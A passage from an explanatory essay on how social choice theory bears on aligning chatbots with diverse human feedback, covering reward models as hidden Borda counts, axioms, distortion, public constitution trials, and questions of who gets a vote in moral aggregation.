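The number *k* sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose *x* and *y* are the only possible answers and were equally likely before training. With a *k* of 1, the chatbot gives *x* 55% of the time, as the raters do. With a *k* of 10, it gives *x* 88% of the time. This does little harm if the raters were nearly indifferent. But if they formed two camps, 45% of them reject the answer that the chatbot gives 88% of the time.

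### A hidden Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, the scores rank the answers as a Borda count would. The Bradley–Terry fit did the same for the drug committee.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to do about her elderly father's dangerous driving. Answer *a* tells her to report him to the licensing authority, *b* suggests talking to him first, and *c* declines to advise her. Sixty percent of raters rank the answers *a*, *b*, *c*. The other 40% dislike the idea of a chatbot telling people to report their parents, and rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Per 100 raters, *b* gets 140 Borda points, *a* gets 120 and *c* gets 40. The fitted model gives *b* the highest score and predicts that raters will choose it over *a* 58% of the time, although only 40% prefer it to *a*.

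Halpern and colleagues observe that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers over answers that some people love and others hate. That may be a good policy for a chatbot that gives moral advice, but a developer who treats disagreement among raters as measurement error hasn't chosen the Borda count for that reason.

The Borda result assumes that the developer compares all pairs of answers equally often, has unlimited data, and lets every answer have its own score. Like any Borda count, the method is also sensitive to near-copies. If the sample contains four wordings of *a*, and raters are evenly split between any two of them, all four score higher than *b*. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this is a practical problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but someone still has to decide how similar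 two answers must be to count as close.

Processing the data differently can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the scores. This turns the method into the Copeland rule. In the example, *a* wins both of its majority contests and comes first, so a step that looks like noise removal changes the advice the woman gets.

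Siththaranjan and colleagues also asked when the scores rank answers by their average value to the raters. The scores do this if raters' deviations from the average have the same distribution for every answer, as in Thurstone's model. Moral disagreement rarely looks like this, because some answers are much more divisive than others. In one example, a chatbot that helps students apply to college learns from users who mostly have high incomes. Most would prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the other 20%. Mentioning it then raises the average value by 3.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out.

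Giving more weight to intense preferences would help in this case, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

### When all the raters agree and the score does not

If every voter prefers answer A to answer B, a Borda count never ranks B above A. Real scoring models can rank B above A, because they calculate scores from features of the answers, using the same weights for every answer, instead of setting each score independently. They do this so that they can also score answers that no rater has seen.

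In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested such models against two standards from social choice theory, for the case where a score is a weighted sum of features. Pareto optimality, which is Arrow's weak Pareto condition applied to scores, requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majorities on all pairs form a ranking, and some set of weights can produce it, the scores follow that ranking. Ge and colleagues proved that the standard way of fitting the weights can violate both, as can a broad family of similar methods.

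This example is adapted from their proof. Six answers differ in clarity and in how firmly they tell the user what to do. For 60% of raters, an answer's value is its firmness plus three times its clarity. The other 40% care only about firmness and prefer less of it.

| Answer | Firmness | Clarity | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 9.00 | −3.0 | 0.85 |
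| 2 | 2.9 | 2.00 | 8.90 | −2.9 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 8.00 | −2.0 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 7.90 | −1.9 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | −1.0 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 4.05 | −0.9 | 0.29 |

Every rater prefers answer 6 to answer 5. The larger group prefers it because it is clearer, and the smaller group because it is less firm. But if all raters compare all 15 pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit scores answer 5 higher, because it gives firmness a weight of about 0.22 and clarity about 0.09. The fit gets this pair wrong because it depends mainly on the other pairs, most of which differ much more in their features. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, since its scores don't follow the ranking shared by 60% of raters.

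Ge and colleagues constructed a rule that meets both standards. It considers only the answers that some set of weights could put first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one that wins the most majority contests. It then fills the other places in the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a different method that achieves the same goal. This method drops some majority comparisons to break any cycles, but never a unanimous one, and then looks for weights that satisfy the rest.

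These theoretical results show what can happen, but not how often it does. Ge and colleagues say they were not trying to outperform existing methods. Raters rarely agree perfectly, but a method that can overrule a unanimous preference gives a minority little assurance.

### How much satisfaction is lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the damage by average satisfaction. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average to the average the method achieves. In their model, each person assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers according to her own Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer's score is β times its value to her. With a β of 5, someone who values *x* at 1 and *y* at 0 chooses *x* 99.3% of the time.

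Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose 10% of people value answer *a* at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 90% value *a* at 0 and every other answer at 0.044. With a β of 5, every answer wins half of its comparisons with every other answer. No rule can then tell *a* apart from the rest, although its average value is 0.10 and theirs is about 0.04. The difference doesn't show up in the comparisons because a preference 23 times as strong does not make someone 23 times as likely to express it.

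Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). When β is 5, this bound is about 2.5, so average satisfaction may be only about 40% of the best achievable. The Borda count does worse than this bound, but its distortion is never more than the square of the bound, which is about 6.4 when β is 5.

The standard method can do far worse when developers limit how far training may change the chatbot, as they usually do. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The scores fit best for the pairs of answers that raters saw most often. If those pairs mostly involve an answer that the chatbot can hardly ever give under the limit, training depends on the scores of the other answers, which may be in the wrong order.

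These are worst cases, and they assume that one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's on a common scale. That assumption fits users who want different things from a chatbot better than it fits people who disagree about what is right. It is unclear what a common scale for moral preferences would measure, as Adler argued about ideal advisors.

### Making the vote explicit

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that if training combines people's judgments anyway, developers should deliberately choose the rule for combining them and let others see it. They expect this to make systems fairer, improve answers to factual questions by drawing on more people, and win broader acceptance.

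One of their proposals adds a voting step to the training method. The developer asks a jury, rather than one rater, to rank a set of answers, combines the rankings by a specified voting rule, and trains on the result. In another proposal, which resembles the food charity's virtual democracy, a model predicts how people with various characteristics would rate each answer, and the developer combines the predictions for a representative population. The chatbot could even do this while running, by drafting many answers, simulating a vote and returning the winner.

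Conitzer and colleagues leave open which voting rule to use, who should vote and whether some raters should count for more. A public rule is easier to exploit. If two raters score an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3, she can lower the average from 5 to 4 by giving it a 0.

The comparison with voting also has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot has an enormous range of possible answers and changes as the data come in. A rule that works well on six sampled answers may not work well on the answers the chatbot eventually gives.

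### Separate scores and lotteries

Developers can fit a separate score for each group of raters instead of one score for everyone. They may group raters by demographic characteristics or by how they choose. The chatbot can then present several views, let the user pick one, or choose among them at random. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of rater and how common each type is.

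Siththaranjan and colleagues took a related approach that doesn't require knowing the groups. Their models estimate a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range is a sign of disagreement. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard score ranked the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, and was almost as good at recognizing helpful answers. Such caution is useful when one of the criteria is safety. On a moral question, it would favor answers that nobody strongly dislikes, even more than the Borda count does.

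Conitzer and colleagues also consider building a separate AI system for each group, much as diners who can't agree on a restaurant may split up. But this could divide people unnecessarily, the systems might conflict, and a national government may need a single system for everyone.

A lottery keeps one system but lets its answers vary. A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability so that, against any single answer or other lottery, at least as many voters on average prefer its result as prefer the alternative. In the original drug committee, *a* beats *b* by a margin of 3, *b* beats *c* by 9 and *c* beats *a* by 1. In a three-way cycle like this, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so *a* gets 9/13, *c* gets 3/13 and *b*, the Borda winner, gets only 1/13.

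Gölz and colleagues show that this rule achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, even when the developer limits how far training may change the chatbot. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback approximates the rule by having the chatbot compete against versions of itself.

But a maximal lottery protects minorities less than its name suggests, because an answer that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote gets all of the probability. The woman asking about her father would always be told to report him, although 40% of raters ranked that answer last. A random choice among separate group models would give the smaller group's favorite answer 40% of the time, but two people with the same problem could get opposite advice.

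### Asking the public to vote on principles

Companies can also ask people about general principles instead of individual answers. In a method called Constitutional AI, developers write a constitution, or list of principles, and a language model uses it to judge which of two answers is better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial, run by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, that put such principles to a public vote. The participants were 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative in age, gender, income and region, but all had at least some familiarity with generative AI. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes to agree, disagree or pass. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements.

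Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, a cutoff they chose to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 85% of the other would score 0.77 and be kept, while one supported by 98% and 60% would score 0.59 and be left out.

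*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. But a principle needed the support of at least 72% of each group, however small, which is a stricter test than majority rule. The process mostly leaves out divisive questions rather than letting a majority settle them. Like Adler's Unanimity Rule, it is least useful where people disagree most. The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict, and much moral disagreement is about such conflicts.

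Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability and gender. The two models performed almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who compared them saw little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The largest difference was equivalent to people preferring one model 53% of the time, and the paper is inconsistent about which model they preferred.

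The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. If so, participants may have wanted this, since many of their principles called for impartiality. People may want a chatbot to stay out of arguments in which they take sides, so a model that copies their opinions doesn't necessarily follow their wishes.

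OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a trial with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts, rather than voting on principles. An AI system ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the system about 80% of the time. Most of the differences concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these differences into proposed changes and adopted several after internal review, but did not check the final proposals with the participants. The 80% figure measures how well the document fits people's choices, not how the trial changed the chatbot. It may also be too high, because OpenAI had trained the ranking system partly on data about human preferences.

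In the same study, participants rated written criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used these ratings to score new answers and tested the scores on 982 people. The scores predicted which answer a person preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One version of the scores used each criterion's average rating, which again makes disagreement look like indifference, because a criterion that half the raters score at 10 and half at −10 has the same average as one that nobody cares about. The other version kept up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues note that it often favors participants' dominant views.

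Who participates also matters. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that some teams in an earlier program found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of how AI models behave.

In all these trials, the company decided how to use the result. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026 after consulting more than a dozen outside reviewers. According to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the company accepts that this document is not a constitution "flowing from the governed".

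Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving the public more power through a randomly selected council of 100 Americans, who would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions from a pool of candidates. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win certain federal contracts. Choosing three could make room for people who disagree, but only if the council's voting rule didn't let the same majority choose all of them.

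## Does voting remove the need for moral theory?

Frazier's council would choose constitutions for AI systems without anyone first having to show which moral theory is right. This is much of the appeal of voting on moral questions. Vincent Conitzer points out in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* that moral reasoning, unlike logic or reasoning about probability, has no framework that most people accept.

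*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) gives two arguments for combining many people's moral views. The first is that a moral AI system doesn't need to give one true answer when people disagree, for instance about lying to protect a relative. It may be enough to learn how much different groups value different things, then either let models of those people vote or use only the values they share. The second is that the combined view may be morally better than any single person's, because individual mistakes cancel out.

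### Which mistakes wash out?

The 2017 paper makes this claim only about idiosyncratic mistakes, for which the jury theorem would lead us to expect it. Voting does not remove a mistake that most voters share, and such a mistake need not be a deep prejudice. The same paper notes that two descriptions of one dilemma can consistently produce different answers. Suppose 55% of people approve of a policy when a survey describes the lives it saves, but only 45% approve when the survey describes the deaths it allows. With 20 people, the result could go either way under both descriptions. With 20,000, a majority will almost certainly approve of the policy under the first description and reject it under the second. Surveying more people reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of the wording.

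Seth Baum (2020) raises a more basic objection in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone who says that crowds give better moral answers needs a standard of "better", and using the crowd's own view as that standard would be circular. So this defense of voting relies on the kind of moral view its supporters hoped to do without.

That goes slightly too far. The jury theorem requires a correct answer to exist, but nobody has to know what it is, just as a jury can be reliable when no one else knows who committed the crime. The defender does need a reason to think that voters do better than chance. For moral questions, such a reason is hard to find without relying on some moral judgments, such as that it was right to abolish slavery.

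### Who gets a vote?

A group can't vote without first settling some ethical questions. Baum argues that whoever sets up a vote must decide who has standing (whose views count), how to measure their views and how to combine them. People can't make these decisions by voting alone, because the result of any vote depends on them. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. The hospital decided who had standing when it let 13 committee members rank the drug schemes and gave the patients no vote.

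About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Leaving children out of a vote may matter little if their parents vote with them in mind, but it can still bias the result. Baum's example is that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Conitzer and colleagues suggest in a 2024 paper on AI alignment that dedicated representatives might speak for small children and animals. Someone would then have to choose the representatives, and a parent and a pediatrician might vote differently.

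Future people can't answer a survey either, and living people tend to value the future less than the present. Suppose a country has one million voters, and ten million people will live there in later generations. If representatives cast one vote for each future person, they win whenever they agree with each other, however the living vote. If they get 10% of the total vote instead, they lose whenever more than about 56% of the living oppose them. Voting on the right share would not settle this, because the result would depend on how many votes the representatives had in that vote.

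Most of the moral question about animals is whether they have standing. Baum imagines robots that run livestock farms. If the robots learn their values only from people, they may continue practices that cause terrible suffering. If they also learn from the animals, they may treat the animals better or, in the extreme case, conclude that they should free them. Researchers could observe a cow's behavior or scan her brain, but they would have to make large assumptions to infer what she values.

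People with abhorrent views are also a hard case, because they can vote but perhaps shouldn't. Some democracies bar convicted criminals from voting, but excluding people for their views requires someone to decide which views are unacceptable. Baum cites Michel Foucault's history of madness to warn that ideas about who is unfit have changed a lot. A few such people do little harm in a simple majority vote. If 1% of voters always choose the cruel option, they change the result only when everyone else is almost evenly split. Excluding them would matter most where cruel views are common, but that is also where a majority is least likely to vote for exclusion.

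### Immediate answers or considered ones?

People also have more than one view to measure. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her behavior would speed, while one that followed her stated views on how people ought to drive would save energy. Either car could be said to follow her values.

The differences can be very large. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, in which discount rates ranged from −6% a year to infinity. At −6%, a benefit ten years away is worth nearly twice as much as the same benefit now, and at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. Some of this variation arises because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from how researchers measured people's preferences.

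One response is to count the views that people would hold after reflection. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they were as intelligent as the AI. As with a theory of ideal advisors, someone must still decide whether people reflect alone or together, how long they reflect, and what to do about any contradictions that remain.

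Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views. The philosopher David Benatar concluded, after careful thought, that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't want humanity to die out before he studied the question, and counts this as a case where reflection made a view worse. Someone convinced by Benatar would say that reflection corrected a mistake. So anyone who judges whether immediate or considered answers are better is already taking a moral position. Conitzer and colleagues add, in the 2024 paper, that people could abuse the power to "correct" answers by removing inconvenient ones.

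### Counting heads or weighing convictions

Yudkowsky also suggested that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. If we simply add up the preferences, the minority's wins when it is more than six times as strong. But adding them requires a common unit, which Adler doubted we could find for moral preferences. Some people also refuse to trade certain values at all. If one person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive, their preferences are infinitely strong in opposite directions. A designer can cap the strength of every preference, but the cap misrepresents both people, because it implies that each would accept some trade.

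A system can also unintentionally give more influence to people who engage with it more intensely. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities by engaging with it repeatedly. Giving each person one vote might have prevented this, but that rule can let the same majority win every time.

Even when each voter has one vote, the result can depend on how a designer groups the voters. Suppose nine voters are divided into three districts of three, and a policy passes if it wins two districts. If four voters support the policy, it passes when they are split two, two and none across the districts, but fails when they are split three, one and none.

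Baum's cases show that no vote is morally neutral, but they don't show that a group needs a complete moral theory before it can vote. The drug committee's members can agree to have one vote each while disagreeing about what medicine is for. Baum accepts that voting may lead designers to impose their own views less, but he thinks that whether to count future people can matter more than whether to vote. A hospital that counts future patients may hold back some of the drug for them, whether it decides by a vote or by calculating total benefit.

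### One photograph, three kinds of aggregation

Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish three tasks that a moral decision can involve:

- Aggregation over values combines considerations such as dignity and historical truth into one verdict.
- Aggregation over uncertainty combines the verdicts that would follow from different possible facts and different moral views.
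- Aggregation over people combines the judgments of different individuals.

Their example is a content-moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the Vietnam War photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The photograph shows a naked child, but it also documents the horrors of war. In one version, three considerations bear on the decision.

| Consideration | Remove the post | Leave it up |
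|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows a naked child | For | Against |
| It is in the public domain | Neutral | For |
| It is a historical document | Against | For |

If the system counts the considerations in favor of each option, leaving the post up wins by two to one. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. If protecting children comes before everything else, the system should remove the post. It may also be unclear whether the audience is mostly children, or whether dignity matters more than historical memory. The system then has to combine several possible verdicts, as a person does when she is unsure which moral theory is right.

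Suppose the company tries to avoid weighing dignity against history by letting its users vote. Each user then has to do the weighing herself, where nobody can inspect it. The company must also decide whether users vote on this photograph, on nudity in general or on how much each consideration matters. As in the research ethics board's case, a vote on the reasons can lead to a different verdict from a vote on the conclusion. The child in the photograph, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is now an adult who may have her own view, and the company must decide whether to give her a veto or just one vote among millions.

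Baum and Slavkovik conclude that aggregating people's judgments moves moral commitments elsewhere, and often hides them, but does not remove them. That seems right, but moving them can be worthwhile. Millions of users may have a better claim to decide than a few employees, and they can reach a verdict without agreeing on the reasons for it.

Baum and Slavkovik present their argument as a disagreement with the 2024 paper by Conitzer and colleagues, but that paper also leaves such choices open, so the two sides are closer than they seem. Halpern and colleagues respond to the worry about hidden commitments by arguing that social choice theory makes these commitments explicit, so that people can compare them. This is a good answer for the voting rule itself, but it helps less with earlier choices, such as what question to ask.

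### Changing the votes before the count

People who care about the outcome may also try to change the inputs to the vote. Under the Borda count, the drug committee elects *b* with 16 points, against 14 for *a* and 9 for *c*. The six members who rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* would prefer *a* to win. If two of them falsely put *b* last, *a* and *b* tie at 14 points, and if a third does the same, *a* wins. But if all six do it, *c*, the option they like least, wins with 15 points.

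Other rules have the same weakness. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that it affects every rule that always picks a single winner from voters' rankings, provided at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator. Under any such rule, for some sets of rankings, a voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her own.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not establish how often voters can gain by misreporting their views, and voters who know little about each other's ballots may have little reason to try. Majority voting between two options avoids the problem, as does taking the median when voters choose a point on a scale and each wants the result as close as possible to her own. The chatbot rater who could lower an average by giving an answer a 0 instead of a 3 would gain nothing under the median.

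People with strong moral convictions may still vote dishonestly. Someone who believes *b* would be a grave wrong may think she has a duty to rank *b* last, even if she thinks *c* is slightly worse. This is especially damaging on the epistemic view, because her ballot is then poor evidence of what she believes.

People can influence a vote in much worse ways. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum notes that designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions or draw favorable districts. Other people can keep opponents from voting, forcibly assimilate them or kill them. If AI systems had standing, someone could mass-produce copies that shared her values. Past genocides against Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nature and future generations, have reduced the weight of those values in any count of people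 alive today.

Some influence on a vote is good, such as the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed who could vote, and the teaching of ethics, which changes what people value. Seth Baum argues that a society needs a standard from outside the vote to tell good influence from bad. If all living adults have standing, for instance, killing opponents breaks no rule of the vote, because the dead have no standing. The objection to killing them has to come from elsewhere, such as the law or a moral theory.

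This outside standard can be minimal. Almost everyone agrees that murder and fraud are wrong, so a group can forbid them without choosing between utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. But people find it much harder to agree on where persuasion ends and propaganda begins.

### Rights that a vote cannot override

A society can also keep some matters out of the vote. Baum and Slavkovik draw on Amartya Sen's 1970 condition that certain individuals have the final say on certain issues. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want her phone to block a nude photograph, and they argue that letting other users decide would violate her autonomy. They suggest that a doctor or a stakeholders' representative might have similar authority in shared systems.

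Sen showed that even very limited rights can conflict with a unanimous preference. Suppose Ann finds the photograph indecent and Ben thinks people should see it. Either only Ann sees it, only Ben does, or neither does. Ann most wants neither of them to see it, but would rather see it herself than let it corrupt Ben. Ben most wants Ann to see it, because he thinks she has more to learn, but would rather see it himself than have neither of them see it.

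If Ann and Ben each control their own phone, "only Ben" ranks above "neither", because Ben wants to look at his. "Neither" ranks above "only Ann", because Ann doesn't want to look at hers. But both prefer "only Ann" to "only Ben", so the collective ranking is a cycle. The natural solution is to ignore people's preferences about each other's phones. That is reasonable, but it puts a right above a unanimous preference, and the reason for doing so is moral.

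Fixing rights in advance works well when people already agree on them. Noothigattu and colleagues' driverless car, for example, uses the vote only when the law doesn't settle what to do. A hospital could likewise forbid any scheme that takes the drug away from patients in the middle of treatment. But the more contested a right is, the more of the original disagreement people must settle before they vote. If the hospital first decides that the sickest patients have a right to the drug, *b* is the only scheme left and there is nothing to vote on.

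Seth Baum also suggests a hybrid in which an AI system mainly maximizes total well-being and lets people vote where this would reduce well-being only slightly. That would limit the harm from a manipulated vote, but people who reject utilitarianism have no reason to accept the limit.

### Are procedures easier to agree on?

Supporters of voting can reply that people who will never agree on a moral theory may still agree on a procedure. People with opposite views on abortion, for example, often accept the same elections. But agreement is easier if they choose the procedure before they know what it will produce. Once the drug committee's members have seen the ballots, they know that plurality elects *a* and Borda elects *b*. Eight of them prefer *a* to *b*, so if each member votes for the rule that elects the scheme they prefer, the vote on the rule becomes a vote on the schemes, and plurality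 wins by 8 to 5. Baum gives the real example of American parties, whose positions on statehood for the District of Columbia match their electoral interests.

A group also agrees more easily when the people who would object have no say. For example, an assembly of men might readily agree that only men should vote.

Other methods need such commitments too. A utilitarian also has to decide whether animals and future people count, and Baum points out that someone could manipulate a system that maximizes happiness by altering how much happiness beings can feel. This is a good reply to the claim that voting is uniquely arbitrary, but making it means accepting that voting is not neutral.

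Methods can still differ in how easily people can correct the moral commitments built into them. Baum and Slavkovik want decisions that people can trace to explicit reasons, challenge and revise. Voters can correct a mistake about who has standing, as men did when they extended the vote to women. But animals and future people cannot campaign for their own inclusion the way women could.
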